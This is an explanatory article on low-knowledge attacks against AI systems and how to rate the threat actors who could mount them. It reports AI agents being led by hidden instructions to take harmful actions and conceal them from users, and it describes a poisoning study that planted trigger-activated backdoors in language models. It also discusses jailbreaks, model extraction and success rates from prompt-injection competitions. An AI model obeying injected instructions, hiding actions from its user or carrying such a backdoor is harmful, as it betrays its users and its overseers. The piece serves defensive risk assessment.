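# Minimum-knowledge attacks on AI systems and the threat actors who can mount them

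## What it means for an attack to need little knowledge

A minimum-knowledge attack on an AI system works even if the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's design, training data or parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). The name echoes a remark by Alina Oprea, a Northeastern University professor who helped write a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced on 4 January 2024. Oprea said that most of the attacks in the catalogue are not hard to carry out and "require minimum knowledge of the AI system" and only modest capabilities. For example, Oprea said, an attacker can corrupt training data by controlling a few dozen samples, a very small share of the full set.

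For someone judging the risk to an AI developer, the remark is alarming and hard to use. "Most" refers to kinds of attack in a catalogue, so it doesn't show how often people try them or how often they work. The remark also doesn't identify who could mount them, since a bored customer and an intelligence service might both know nothing about the target. Assessors describe threat actors, the people or groups who might attack a system, by their skill, resources, persistence and aim.

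### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a working model misreads it, as when markings on a stop sign lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in the training data that corrupts what the model learns. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or details by collecting its answers.

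The other two kinds concern models that generate text or images. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, a safeguard being any measure meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring or access limits. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, a web page or an email for instance, and the model then follows them against its user's wishes. It is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The person behind a jailbreak is normally the user; with prompt injection the user is often the victim. (NIST's name for this attack is "indirect" prompt injection, and its catalogue uses the bare term more widely, for some attacks by users as well.)

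### White, grey and black boxes

Attacks are usually classified as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the revised edition of NIST's catalogue, gives the definitions that most assessors will meet first. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). The definition also covers attackers who know which defences are in place and adapt to them. A black-box attack assumes minimal knowledge, sometimes none. The attacker may be able to send queries and read the answers, but has no other information about how the developer trained the model. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or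 the parameters but not the training data, or might hold data resembling what the developer used.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because these attacks assume no knowledge of the system and use interfaces that are already open for normal use. A black-box attacker needs nothing that an ordinary customer lacks, though the attack may still be difficult. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle both images and text, notes that black-box methods are typically somewhat less efficient but work on more systems. White-box attacks rest on what Vassilev and colleagues call very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

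The scale so far measures knowledge, but in practice authors shift to defining attackers by their access. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who can only submit instructions and observe the output, and leaves grey-box attackers out of its formal model. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of AI agents, meaning models that plan and use tools on their own. They also define the black-box case by access to inputs and outputs, call it the most realistic case, and report that several high-impact attacks on agents need no inside knowledge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a test of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, has a black-box setting in which the attacker also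 sees logits, the numerical scores behind a model's choice of words. Many ordinary chatbot users never see these scores. Two papers can therefore both report a successful "black-box" attack while assuming quite different attackers.

### Five things that "little knowledge" runs together

Access is not the only thing people confuse with knowledge. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) rates attacks on language models by "sophistication". An attack rates low if it takes a single step, needs less expertise, or needs no internal knowledge of the model, and high if it needs specialised skills or in-depth knowledge. An attack that only a specialist could devise but that requires no knowledge of the model's internals therefore meets both definitions.

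Security engineers in other fields met this problem long ago and dealt with it by assessing each thing an attacker needs separately. Under Common Criteria (2022), the international scheme for evaluating the security of computing products, an evaluator who finds a weakness reports the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need to exploit it. The same approach works for AI with some adjustment.

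| What the attacker may have little of | What it covers | Nearest factor in Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Its design, training data, parameters and safeguards | Knowledge of the target |
| Access to the model | Sending it queries, placing material where it will learn from it or read it, changing its parameters | Opportunity |
| Technical skill | General command of machine learning and computer security | Expertise |
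| Resources | Money, time, computing power, accounts, helpers | Time and equipment |
| Expertise in the harmful field | Chemistry, fraud, malware, or whatever else the attacker wants the model's help with | None |

The terms white box, grey box and black box belong only in the first row. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses them this way, as values of the "knowledge" factor, and scores the other four factors separately.

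Data poisoning shows most clearly that access to a model is different from knowledge of it. A person who plants material on a website that a developer later collects for training has a kind of access that most paying customers lack, but may know nothing about the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* cites work in which poisoning succeeded even though the attacker did not know which model would be deployed. At the other extreme, a person who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are available for anyone to download and run, has all of those parameters but may not understand any of them.

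Knowledge and skill are easy to confuse because people who know a system well are often experts. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) defines expertise as a general grasp of principles, product types and attack methods, and knowledge of the system as specific to the target. An insider can therefore know the system without having much expertise. Adding scores for the two can hide this difference. In the example values from a car-industry scale that *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reproduces, an attack scores 6 points if it needs an expert and 0 if it needs only a layman, plus 7 if it relies on confidential information and 0 if it relies on public information. An attack by an expert using public documents therefore totals 6, and one by a layman with a leaked confidential file totals 7. The totals are nearly the same, even though the attackers are different and stopping them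 would take different measures.

The last row of the table has no counterpart in the older scheme, probably because in ordinary product security the break-in is itself the harm. A thief who extracts the secret key from a payment card already has what they wanted. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into describing a dangerous process has a page of text, which is useful only to the extent that they can spot its mistakes and carry out the process. Their skill therefore affects uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it. A jailbreak that any beginner can use may give a beginner very little uplift but give a trained person a good deal.

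The five can diverge widely, even between two black-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe work by Carlini and colleagues, who had no access to the internals of several commercial language models but worked out previously unknown details of their structure by sending queries. That attack took unusual skill, and very few people could have carried it out. A novice who copies someone else's published jailbreak is also mounting a black-box attack, through the same sort of interface and with just as little knowledge of the model's internals, but nearly anyone who can find the text can do this for as long as it keeps working.

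A novice who uses someone else's jailbreak relies on the skill of the person who found it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, sets out a smartcard scheme that accounts for this by scoring each attack twice, once for identifying the weakness and once for exploiting it. The expertise score for identifying a weakness ranges from 0 for a layman to 7 for multiple experts, and the score for exploiting it ranges from 0 to 6. An attack can therefore get the highest expertise score for identification and zero for exploitation. Assessors of AI systems have good reason to score the two separately as well, because so many discoveries in this field are published in papers and posts.

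### Why engineers assume the attacker knows everything

Focusing on what attackers lack runs against an old rule of security engineering. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

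Every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and quick to replace. An army can change a key overnight, but not the design of every cipher device it has issued.

The argument applies fairly well to AI. An attacker who starts with little knowledge can acquire more. Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who learns a model's architecture and parameters can then use white-box methods on it. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) warns that fixed defences may give a false sense of security, since an attacker who learns enough about them can modify the attack to get past them. Research supports this warning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak opponents and then failed against stronger ones, and Tramèr and colleagues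 got around 13 defences by tailoring their attacks to them.

The analogy with ciphers is limited. Kerckhoffs could tell designers to put all their security into the key, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of a key. Some cryptographic methods also come with proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and that developers adopt defences because they appear to work. Testing a model against a fully informed attacker therefore shows only whether it withstands the attempts that attacker makes.

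### Why an assessor also needs to know how little suffices

Assuming a worst-case attacker is the right way to test a defence but a poor way to estimate how many people can defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* grants its attackers large amounts of computing power and tests only whether a defence is effective, leaving aside how much effort an attacker needs to defeat it. An assessor of threat actors has to ask about that effort. If a safeguard fails only against someone who has the model's parameters and months of specialist time, the developer has only a few threat actors to worry about, but if it also fails against a copied paragraph, the developer has to consider everyone with an account.

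If a safeguard holds against a well-informed expert, that is strong evidence that it will also hold against less capable people, provided the attackers differ only in knowledge and skill. An expert who can only send queries may fail where a novice who can edit a document that the model reads will succeed. If the safeguard fails against the expert, the test reveals little about how many other people could have broken it. A test by a novice is informative mainly when the safeguard fails.

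Any finding about the minimum is also provisional. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit. The true minimum may therefore be lower than the least knowledge anyone has needed so far.

Not everyone who could attack an AI system will do so. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that a reasonable attacker who can reach the same goal with fewer resources by a route that avoids the AI system will probably take it, and will turn back to the AI system if that route closes. Assessors therefore speak of marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. An easy attack on a model adds little risk if the attacker could have done as well with a search engine.

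The knowledge an attack needs changes over time, and mostly falls, so a statement that an attack needs expert knowledge should include a date. Common Criteria evaluators assume that vulnerability information and sophisticated attack tools on the internet can substantially increase what a given attacker can do. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* shows how much advances in expert knowledge can change an attack's rating. Raters score time and expertise against what experts currently know, and as that changes, the two scores can shift by up to 16 points combined, on a scale where a total of 13 or less already means that an attack is highly feasible. AI may also reduce the knowledge needed. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues used AI agents against computer memory protections whose makers rely partly on secrecy, and they now think it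 unclear whether that secrecy will keep providing a measurable benefit.

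## What each kind of attack requires of the attacker

An assessor who knows only that an attack is black-box still lacks most of what they need to know about the attacker. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), covers 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "dog" or "stop sign". Some of the attackers cannot test anything on the target beforehand, while others send it thousands of pictures and read a full set of scores each time. The survey therefore sorts the attacks along four dimensions.

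### Four dimensions of a black-box attack

Query access is the ability to send inputs to the target and see its responses before the real attempt. Someone writing malware to evade a victim's detection system may not have this access, because only the victim can run that system. A customer with an account usually can send queries and adjust each one based on the last response. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion may still keep the number of queries low.

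Systems also differ in how much each answer reveals. A face-recognition service might return only "match" or "no match". Many commercial services add confidence scores for the few most likely labels, and some systems return a score for every label they know. With each extra score, the attacker can better tell whether the last change to the picture helped.

The other two dimensions are the quality and quantity of the data that the attacker starts with. Quality depends on how closely the data resembles the target's training data, and Suya and colleagues distinguish no overlap, partial overlap and complete overlap. Quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a useful model on the data. That model can serve as a stand-in for the target. The attacker uses full access to its internals to find inputs that fool the stand-in, then tries them on the target. A public model can serve the same purpose,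 so an attacker with no data may still benefit from data that somebody else collected.

These differences change the results a lot. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack that uses only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that use every score nearly always succeeded. Stand-in models matter about as much. One attack needed an average of 2,317 queries without them, but only 117 when Suya and colleagues started it from pictures that already fooled four stand-in models. Both versions count as black-box and succeeded every time.

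Attackers can often gather plenty of pictures that only loosely resemble the target's training data, but in their survey Suya and colleagues found no published attack designed for that situation. They found only one designed for services that return a few top scores, although such services are common. If an assessor finds no published attack for a given set of conditions, researchers may simply have neglected those conditions.

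### What language models and agents add

The four dimensions carry over to language models, but they leave out three things that often decide whether an attack works.

One requirement is knowledge of the safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue for NIST has a separate heading for attacker knowledge in its chapter on predictive AI, which includes image classifiers. Its chapter on generative AI has no such heading and classifies attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals and capabilities. Knowledge still matters in attacks on generative AI, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot gains far more from knowing whether a separate filter checks the answers and what makes the company suspend an account than from knowing how many layers the network has, which helps little.

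Another is the reuse of published attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public competition to break AI agents, describes attacks that kept working across many tasks and models with minimal changes. One of them succeeded on 58% of the tested tasks against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with little changed except the harmful request. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the same platform, Zou put the share of attacks that also work on other models at 15% to 50%. Someone who reuses such an attack needs to find it and have an account, but needs none of the data or stand-in models that Suya and colleagues grade.

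The last requirement is control of material that the model will read, which can be very easy or very hard to get. Anyone can email an address that an agent monitors, and anyone with a customer account may be able to post a product review. To change a document on a company's internal network, an outsider first has to break in by ordinary means. In 2024, NIST described attacks of this harder kind as "abuse attacks", in which false information reaches the AI from a legitimate source that has been compromised. An assessor should therefore list everything the agent reads and who can write to each source.

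### Grading the five kinds of attack

The grades in this table apply to an attacker using a known method against a target without unusual defences. They describe the least that seems to suffice and exclude what it takes to discover the method.

| Requirement | Evasion | Jailbreak | Model extraction | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | None, with a good stand-in model | Few | Many, sometimes millions | None | None |
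| Detail in the answers | None, though scores save queries | The text of the answer | At least a label per query | None | None |
| Quality of the attacker's data | High, or a similar public model | No data needed | Low for some methods | Material made for the purpose | No data needed |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Little, with a public model | None | Little for some methods | A few hundred documents in the largest test | One message, file or page |
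| Knowledge of the safeguards | Little | Little while a copied attack works | Limits on queries and accounts | How the developer filters data | What the agent can do, and what checks it |
| Gain from published attacks | Moderate | High | Moderate: the queries still cost money | Moderate: access is still needed | High |
| Control of material | The input itself | The attacker's own prompt | The attacker's own queries | Part of the training data | Something the agent will read |

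Every attack in the table has at least one requirement that isn't low. Model extraction needs hardly any special material, but it takes many queries, which the attacker has to pay for and the developer can count. Data poisoning requires no contact with the finished model, so a developer won't find the attacker by monitoring accounts. Prompt injection appears to require little in nearly every row, and its difficulty depends mostly on who can write to what the agent reads.

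A grade can also change when the attacker's aim changes. Suya and colleagues point out that it is much easier to make a classifier give any wrong answer than one particular wrong answer, and that models trained to resist such attacks are harder still to fool. An assessor should grade the version of the attack that would cause the harm. For example, it is easier to stop a camera from recognising you than to make it recognise you as the head of security.

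### How few poisoned documents suffice

NIST's announcement does not specify which model or stage of training Oprea's figure of a few dozen poisoned samples applies to. For large language models, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Under this assumption, poisoning becomes less practical as models grow.

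In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption and found it wrong for the attack they studied. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI). The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

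The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. For the two smallest model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text, to see whether more clean text would dilute the poison. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

The poisoned documents carried a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger phrase appears. In this case the behaviour was harmless, as the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any model size.

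Just 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest model and the largest, where they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

The team checked the result in other settings. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison making up from 0.1% to 5% of the data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the percentage. They also tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, by teaching the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000,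 success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The pattern also held for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

The study is strong evidence against judging this risk by the percentage of training data that is poisoned. It is much weaker evidence that someone could poison a commercial model with 250 web pages, and Souly and colleagues write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". When they trained models from scratch, they tested only backdoors that make a model produce gibberish. Anthropic notes in its account of the work that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get past safety training. The largest commercial models have far more than the 13 billion parameters of the largest model tested, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents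 needed stays constant at that scale.

It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a developer's training. When Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They call earlier findings inconclusive. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived later safety training, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but it did not plant them during the initial training on web text.

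The biggest unknown for an assessor is whether an attacker can get documents into the training data. The experimenters put theirs in directly, whereas a real attacker has to get a developer to collect and keep them. Anthropic argues that this, more than the number of documents, was always the attacker's main obstacle, since someone who could count on getting a single page in would not need many. Developers also clean the data they collect. Anthropic says it deduplicated and automatically classified training data for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), but not how well these steps catch deliberate poison. However, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in training data, or about 0.27% of one widely used public dataset. If that estimate is even roughly right, an attacker could get in far more than 250 documents.

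Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer can inspect the data and the model. This advantage depends on the developer finding the poisoned documents. NIST observed that training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter successfully, and 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens are hard for automatic filters to find too.

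Oprea's "few dozen" is therefore too low for the one attack that researchers have tested at this scale, though it may be right for smaller models or other stages of training. The best current figure for a large language model is a few hundred documents. How hard it is to get them into the training data is still a matter of judgement, and the assessor should record it as such.

### Public tests of prompt injection

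The evidence is far better for prompt injection, because companies and governments have paid many people to try it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed many times.

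The competition covered both direct attacks, typed by the person chatting with the agent, and indirect attacks, which are prompt injection proper. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct attacks 5.7%. If 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, the overall rate was about 3.4%, which is lower than both averages, so the averages must rest on a different count. The gap is still large enough to suggest that agents trust what they read too much.

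*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that tested only hidden instructions and set a harder task. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called software tools such as email or shopping systems (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%).

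*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a third set of figures, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. These figures measure how often an attacker gets through within 15 attempts, so they are not comparable with those from the competitions. Gray Swan published the rates of individual models for the 2025 competition, and the news site The Decoder reported the range.

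| Test | What the rate counts | Success rates by model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, spring 2025 (direct and indirect attacks) | Successes per attempt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9%, GPT-4o 2.4%, o3 2.5%; highest of all models 6.7% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 (indirect attacks) | Successes per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3%, Kimi K2 4.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% |
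| Benchmark that Schneier quotes, July 2026 (indirect attacks) | Success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Claude Mythos 5 2.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 5.9%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%, GPT-5.5 20.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Luna 43.9% |

Anthropic's models did best in all three tests, but Anthropic proposed the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and published the July 2026 figures itself. In the competition, at least, favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking, because the organisers hid the models' names from participants and most models faced a similar number of attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

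Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their hidden instructions and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would usually have to guess or find out both. The organisers also asked developers to turn off the separate filters that many commercial products have. But an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, so even a 0.5% success rate is concerning if many of them are hostile.

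Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. An assessor can therefore learn little from a claim that a model "resists 99.5% of attacks" without knowing how good the attacks were and how many an attacker can make.

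Assessors need to measure an attack's success rate at the number of attempts they care about, because calculating it from the single-attempt rate can overstate it. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, where *p* was 4.7%, this formula gives 99% after a hundred attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where *p* was 3.1%, it gives about 38% after fifteen attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The likely reason is that some situations are easy to exploit and others resist nearly every attack, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one.

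The setting also affects whether an attack succeeds. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

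Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. In the benchmark that Schneier quotes, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 variants and Luna the least. OpenAI's own tests put them in the opposite order, so a developer who relied on one test might choose the model that did worst in the other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

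Schneier, a security expert, thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures fit that view, so an assessor who grades prompt injection should name the model, the setting and the date.

### How grading goes wrong

An attack described as "black-box" may still require many queries. One that needs 2,317 queries per picture is infeasible if the target locks an account after twenty, but easy if the attacker has a copy of the target that answers without limit. Suya and colleagues give a realistic example of unlimited queries: a company ships a model inside an encrypted part of the customer's own device, where the customer can't read the parameters but can query the model freely. Some preparatory attacks need far more queries. Copying a model or reconstructing its training data can take millions,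 and Suya and colleagues cite a method that uses at least 4 million against models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. The attacker has to do this only once, though, and can use the results in every later attack.

An attack that needs no queries can still take a lot of work, which the attacker does on a stand-in model. Researchers often stop this work after a fixed number of rounds to compare methods fairly. When Suya and colleagues let the methods run longer, one method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. A published failure may therefore show only that the experimenters stopped early, which a patient attacker has no reason to do.

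The effort of finding an attack and the effort of using it should be graded separately, as they are in the smartcard scheme. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and roughly 60 worked, or about one in 200. These participants were competing for a share of $40,000 and could see far more than a real attacker would. Once someone had found an attack, however, other people could have used it with almost no effort. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time.

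Attacks found on weak models were much less useful. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models in these transfer tests, worked on Opus 4.5. So an assessor who learns of a newly published attack should ask which model it first succeeded against. If that model was among the most robust, the attack probably threatens many others, including models it hasn't been tried on.

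The attacks that others can copy may come from very few people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other participants supplied the next three groups.

The grades for finding an attack and for using it also change differently over time. Once an attack is published, later attackers usually don't have to discover it themselves, since nobody can make it secret again. Using it can suddenly become harder if the developer retrains the model or adds a filter that catches the known text, and it becomes easier again when someone finds a variant that gets through. Dziemian and colleagues found that the same attack on an unchanged model did not always work a second time, so a copied attack that fails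 once may succeed on the next try.

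## The range of attackers, from casual users to states

After establishing what an attack requires, an assessor works out who could meet those requirements and would want to. The table below lists six levels of attacker, from people who misuse a chatbot out of boredom to national governments. Insiders have a separate row because they already have access, which can replace skill.

| Threat actor | Typical aims | Skill | Money and time | Tolerance of being caught |
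|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Curiosity, amusement, forbidden content, a grudge | Ordinary computer use | Almost no money; minutes or hours | Will risk an account, but not arrest |
| Low-skilled criminals | Money, through fraud or extortion | Can follow instructions and run other people's tools | Up to about $1,000; days | Will lose many accounts, but fear arrest |
| Skilled individuals | Money, reputation, a cause, the challenge | Can adapt attacks and sometimes discover them | Up to about $10,000; weeks | Varies: some publish under their own names, others hide |
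| Organised groups | Profit, sometimes politics | Several experienced specialists | Up to about $1 million; months | Expect to lose accounts and tools |
| Expert-backed teams | A harm that takes knowledge of a field, such as a chemical weapon | Strong in that field, perhaps weak in computer security | Moderate; months or years | Low until the work is finished, because discovery would end it |
| States | Espionage, sabotage, military advantage | The best available in most fields | $10 million to $1 billion for one operation; a year or more | Little fear of arrest, but often a strong wish to stay hidden |
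| Insiders | Revenge, money, spying for others; sometimes no harmful aim | Anything from none to expert | Often little of either | Low for someone who wants to keep the job, high for someone bent on revenge |

Most of the sums of money follow RAND's scale, described below. The last column is a judgement, because none of the published scales rates it. The table includes it because developers usually respond to misuse by closing the account, which may deter someone with years of work in a personal account but barely slows a criminal who uses stolen ones.

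Higher-ranked attackers aren't stronger in every respect. An expert-backed team may have less money than a ransomware gang and know less about computers, but it ranks higher because its members can tell whether a model's answer about a chemical process is right, and can then act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) mentions such teams in connection with new chemical and biological weapons.

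### What the published scales were built for

The US research organisation RAND (2024) built its scale to help developers decide how well to protect a model's weights (its parameters) against theft. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level describes an operation, meaning one attempt on a target and the people, money and time behind it. The same hackers can therefore be at OC3 when they work on one target for months and at OC1 when they attack thousands of targets indiscriminately.

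| Level | People | Budget | Time | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with some limited professional expertise in security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable in security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
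| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five capacities. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand an OC3 operation. RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up a list of measures for each level. SL1 means using ordinary commercial security products sensibly, and SL2 means following industry best practice throughout the company. At SL3 the developer sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the parameters. At SL4 it isolates the machines that store them and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. In *Securing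 AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same five capacities to the theft of research know-how. They think some measures at the top two levels might need government help.

RAND's analysis covers model extraction but omits most minimum-knowledge attacks, including data poisoning, most prompt injection and the misuse of a model through its normal interface. The lowest level of its scale, OC1, is also too broad to distinguish between low-skill attackers. It has no lower limit, so it groups a teenager who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum with a person who has some professional training and spends several days on the attack.

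STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats, has a finer scale for beginners. Analysts use it to describe attackers they have come across. OASIS Open (2025), the standards body that publishes it, lists seven levels of sophistication, which depend largely on how much of the work an attacker takes from other people:

- "None": runs tools without understanding them and cannot launch a targeted attack.
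- "Minimal": uses well-known tools against known weaknesses, often without fully understanding them.
- "Intermediate": understands the tools and plans the attack, but relies on others to make them.
- "Advanced": makes new tools, but relies on others to find the weaknesses.
- "Expert": finds unknown weaknesses as well.
- "Innovator": typically belongs to a well-funded team that discovers weaknesses and invents new kinds of attack.
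- "Strategic": works for a state that can plant weaknesses in products before customers receive them.

OASIS Open rates attackers' resources separately from their skill, because a brilliant attacker may have very few resources and a beginner may have those of a crime ring. The resource scale in *6.2 Attack Resource Level* has six levels, from an individual acting alone to a national government. The two scales overlap at the top of the skill scale, where the definitions of "innovator" and "strategic" already include money or a state.

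Hamin and Scott's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, uses only two profiles, the novice and the sophisticated attacker. This is enough to separate the two policy problems the report discusses, but choosing safeguards requires more profiles. The first problem is that AI might make spies and other advanced hackers more effective, which would mainly threaten sensitive systems. The second is that AI might allow many more people to become passable hackers, exposing ordinary organisations to a surge of mediocre attacks. Hamin and Scott suspect that these organisations would cope badly, because attackers already breach many of them through simple tricks and outdated software.

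### One attacker, three ratings

The scales agree fairly well on how to classify a typical spy agency or a typical bored teenager, but they disagree about people whose levels of money, skill and access don't match. The table below applies the published definitions to three invented people.

| Attacker | RAND | OASIS Open | Hamin and Scott |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich amateur with $1 million and no technical skill | OC1 alone, OC3 if the money buys ten professionals | Very low skill, high resources | Novice |
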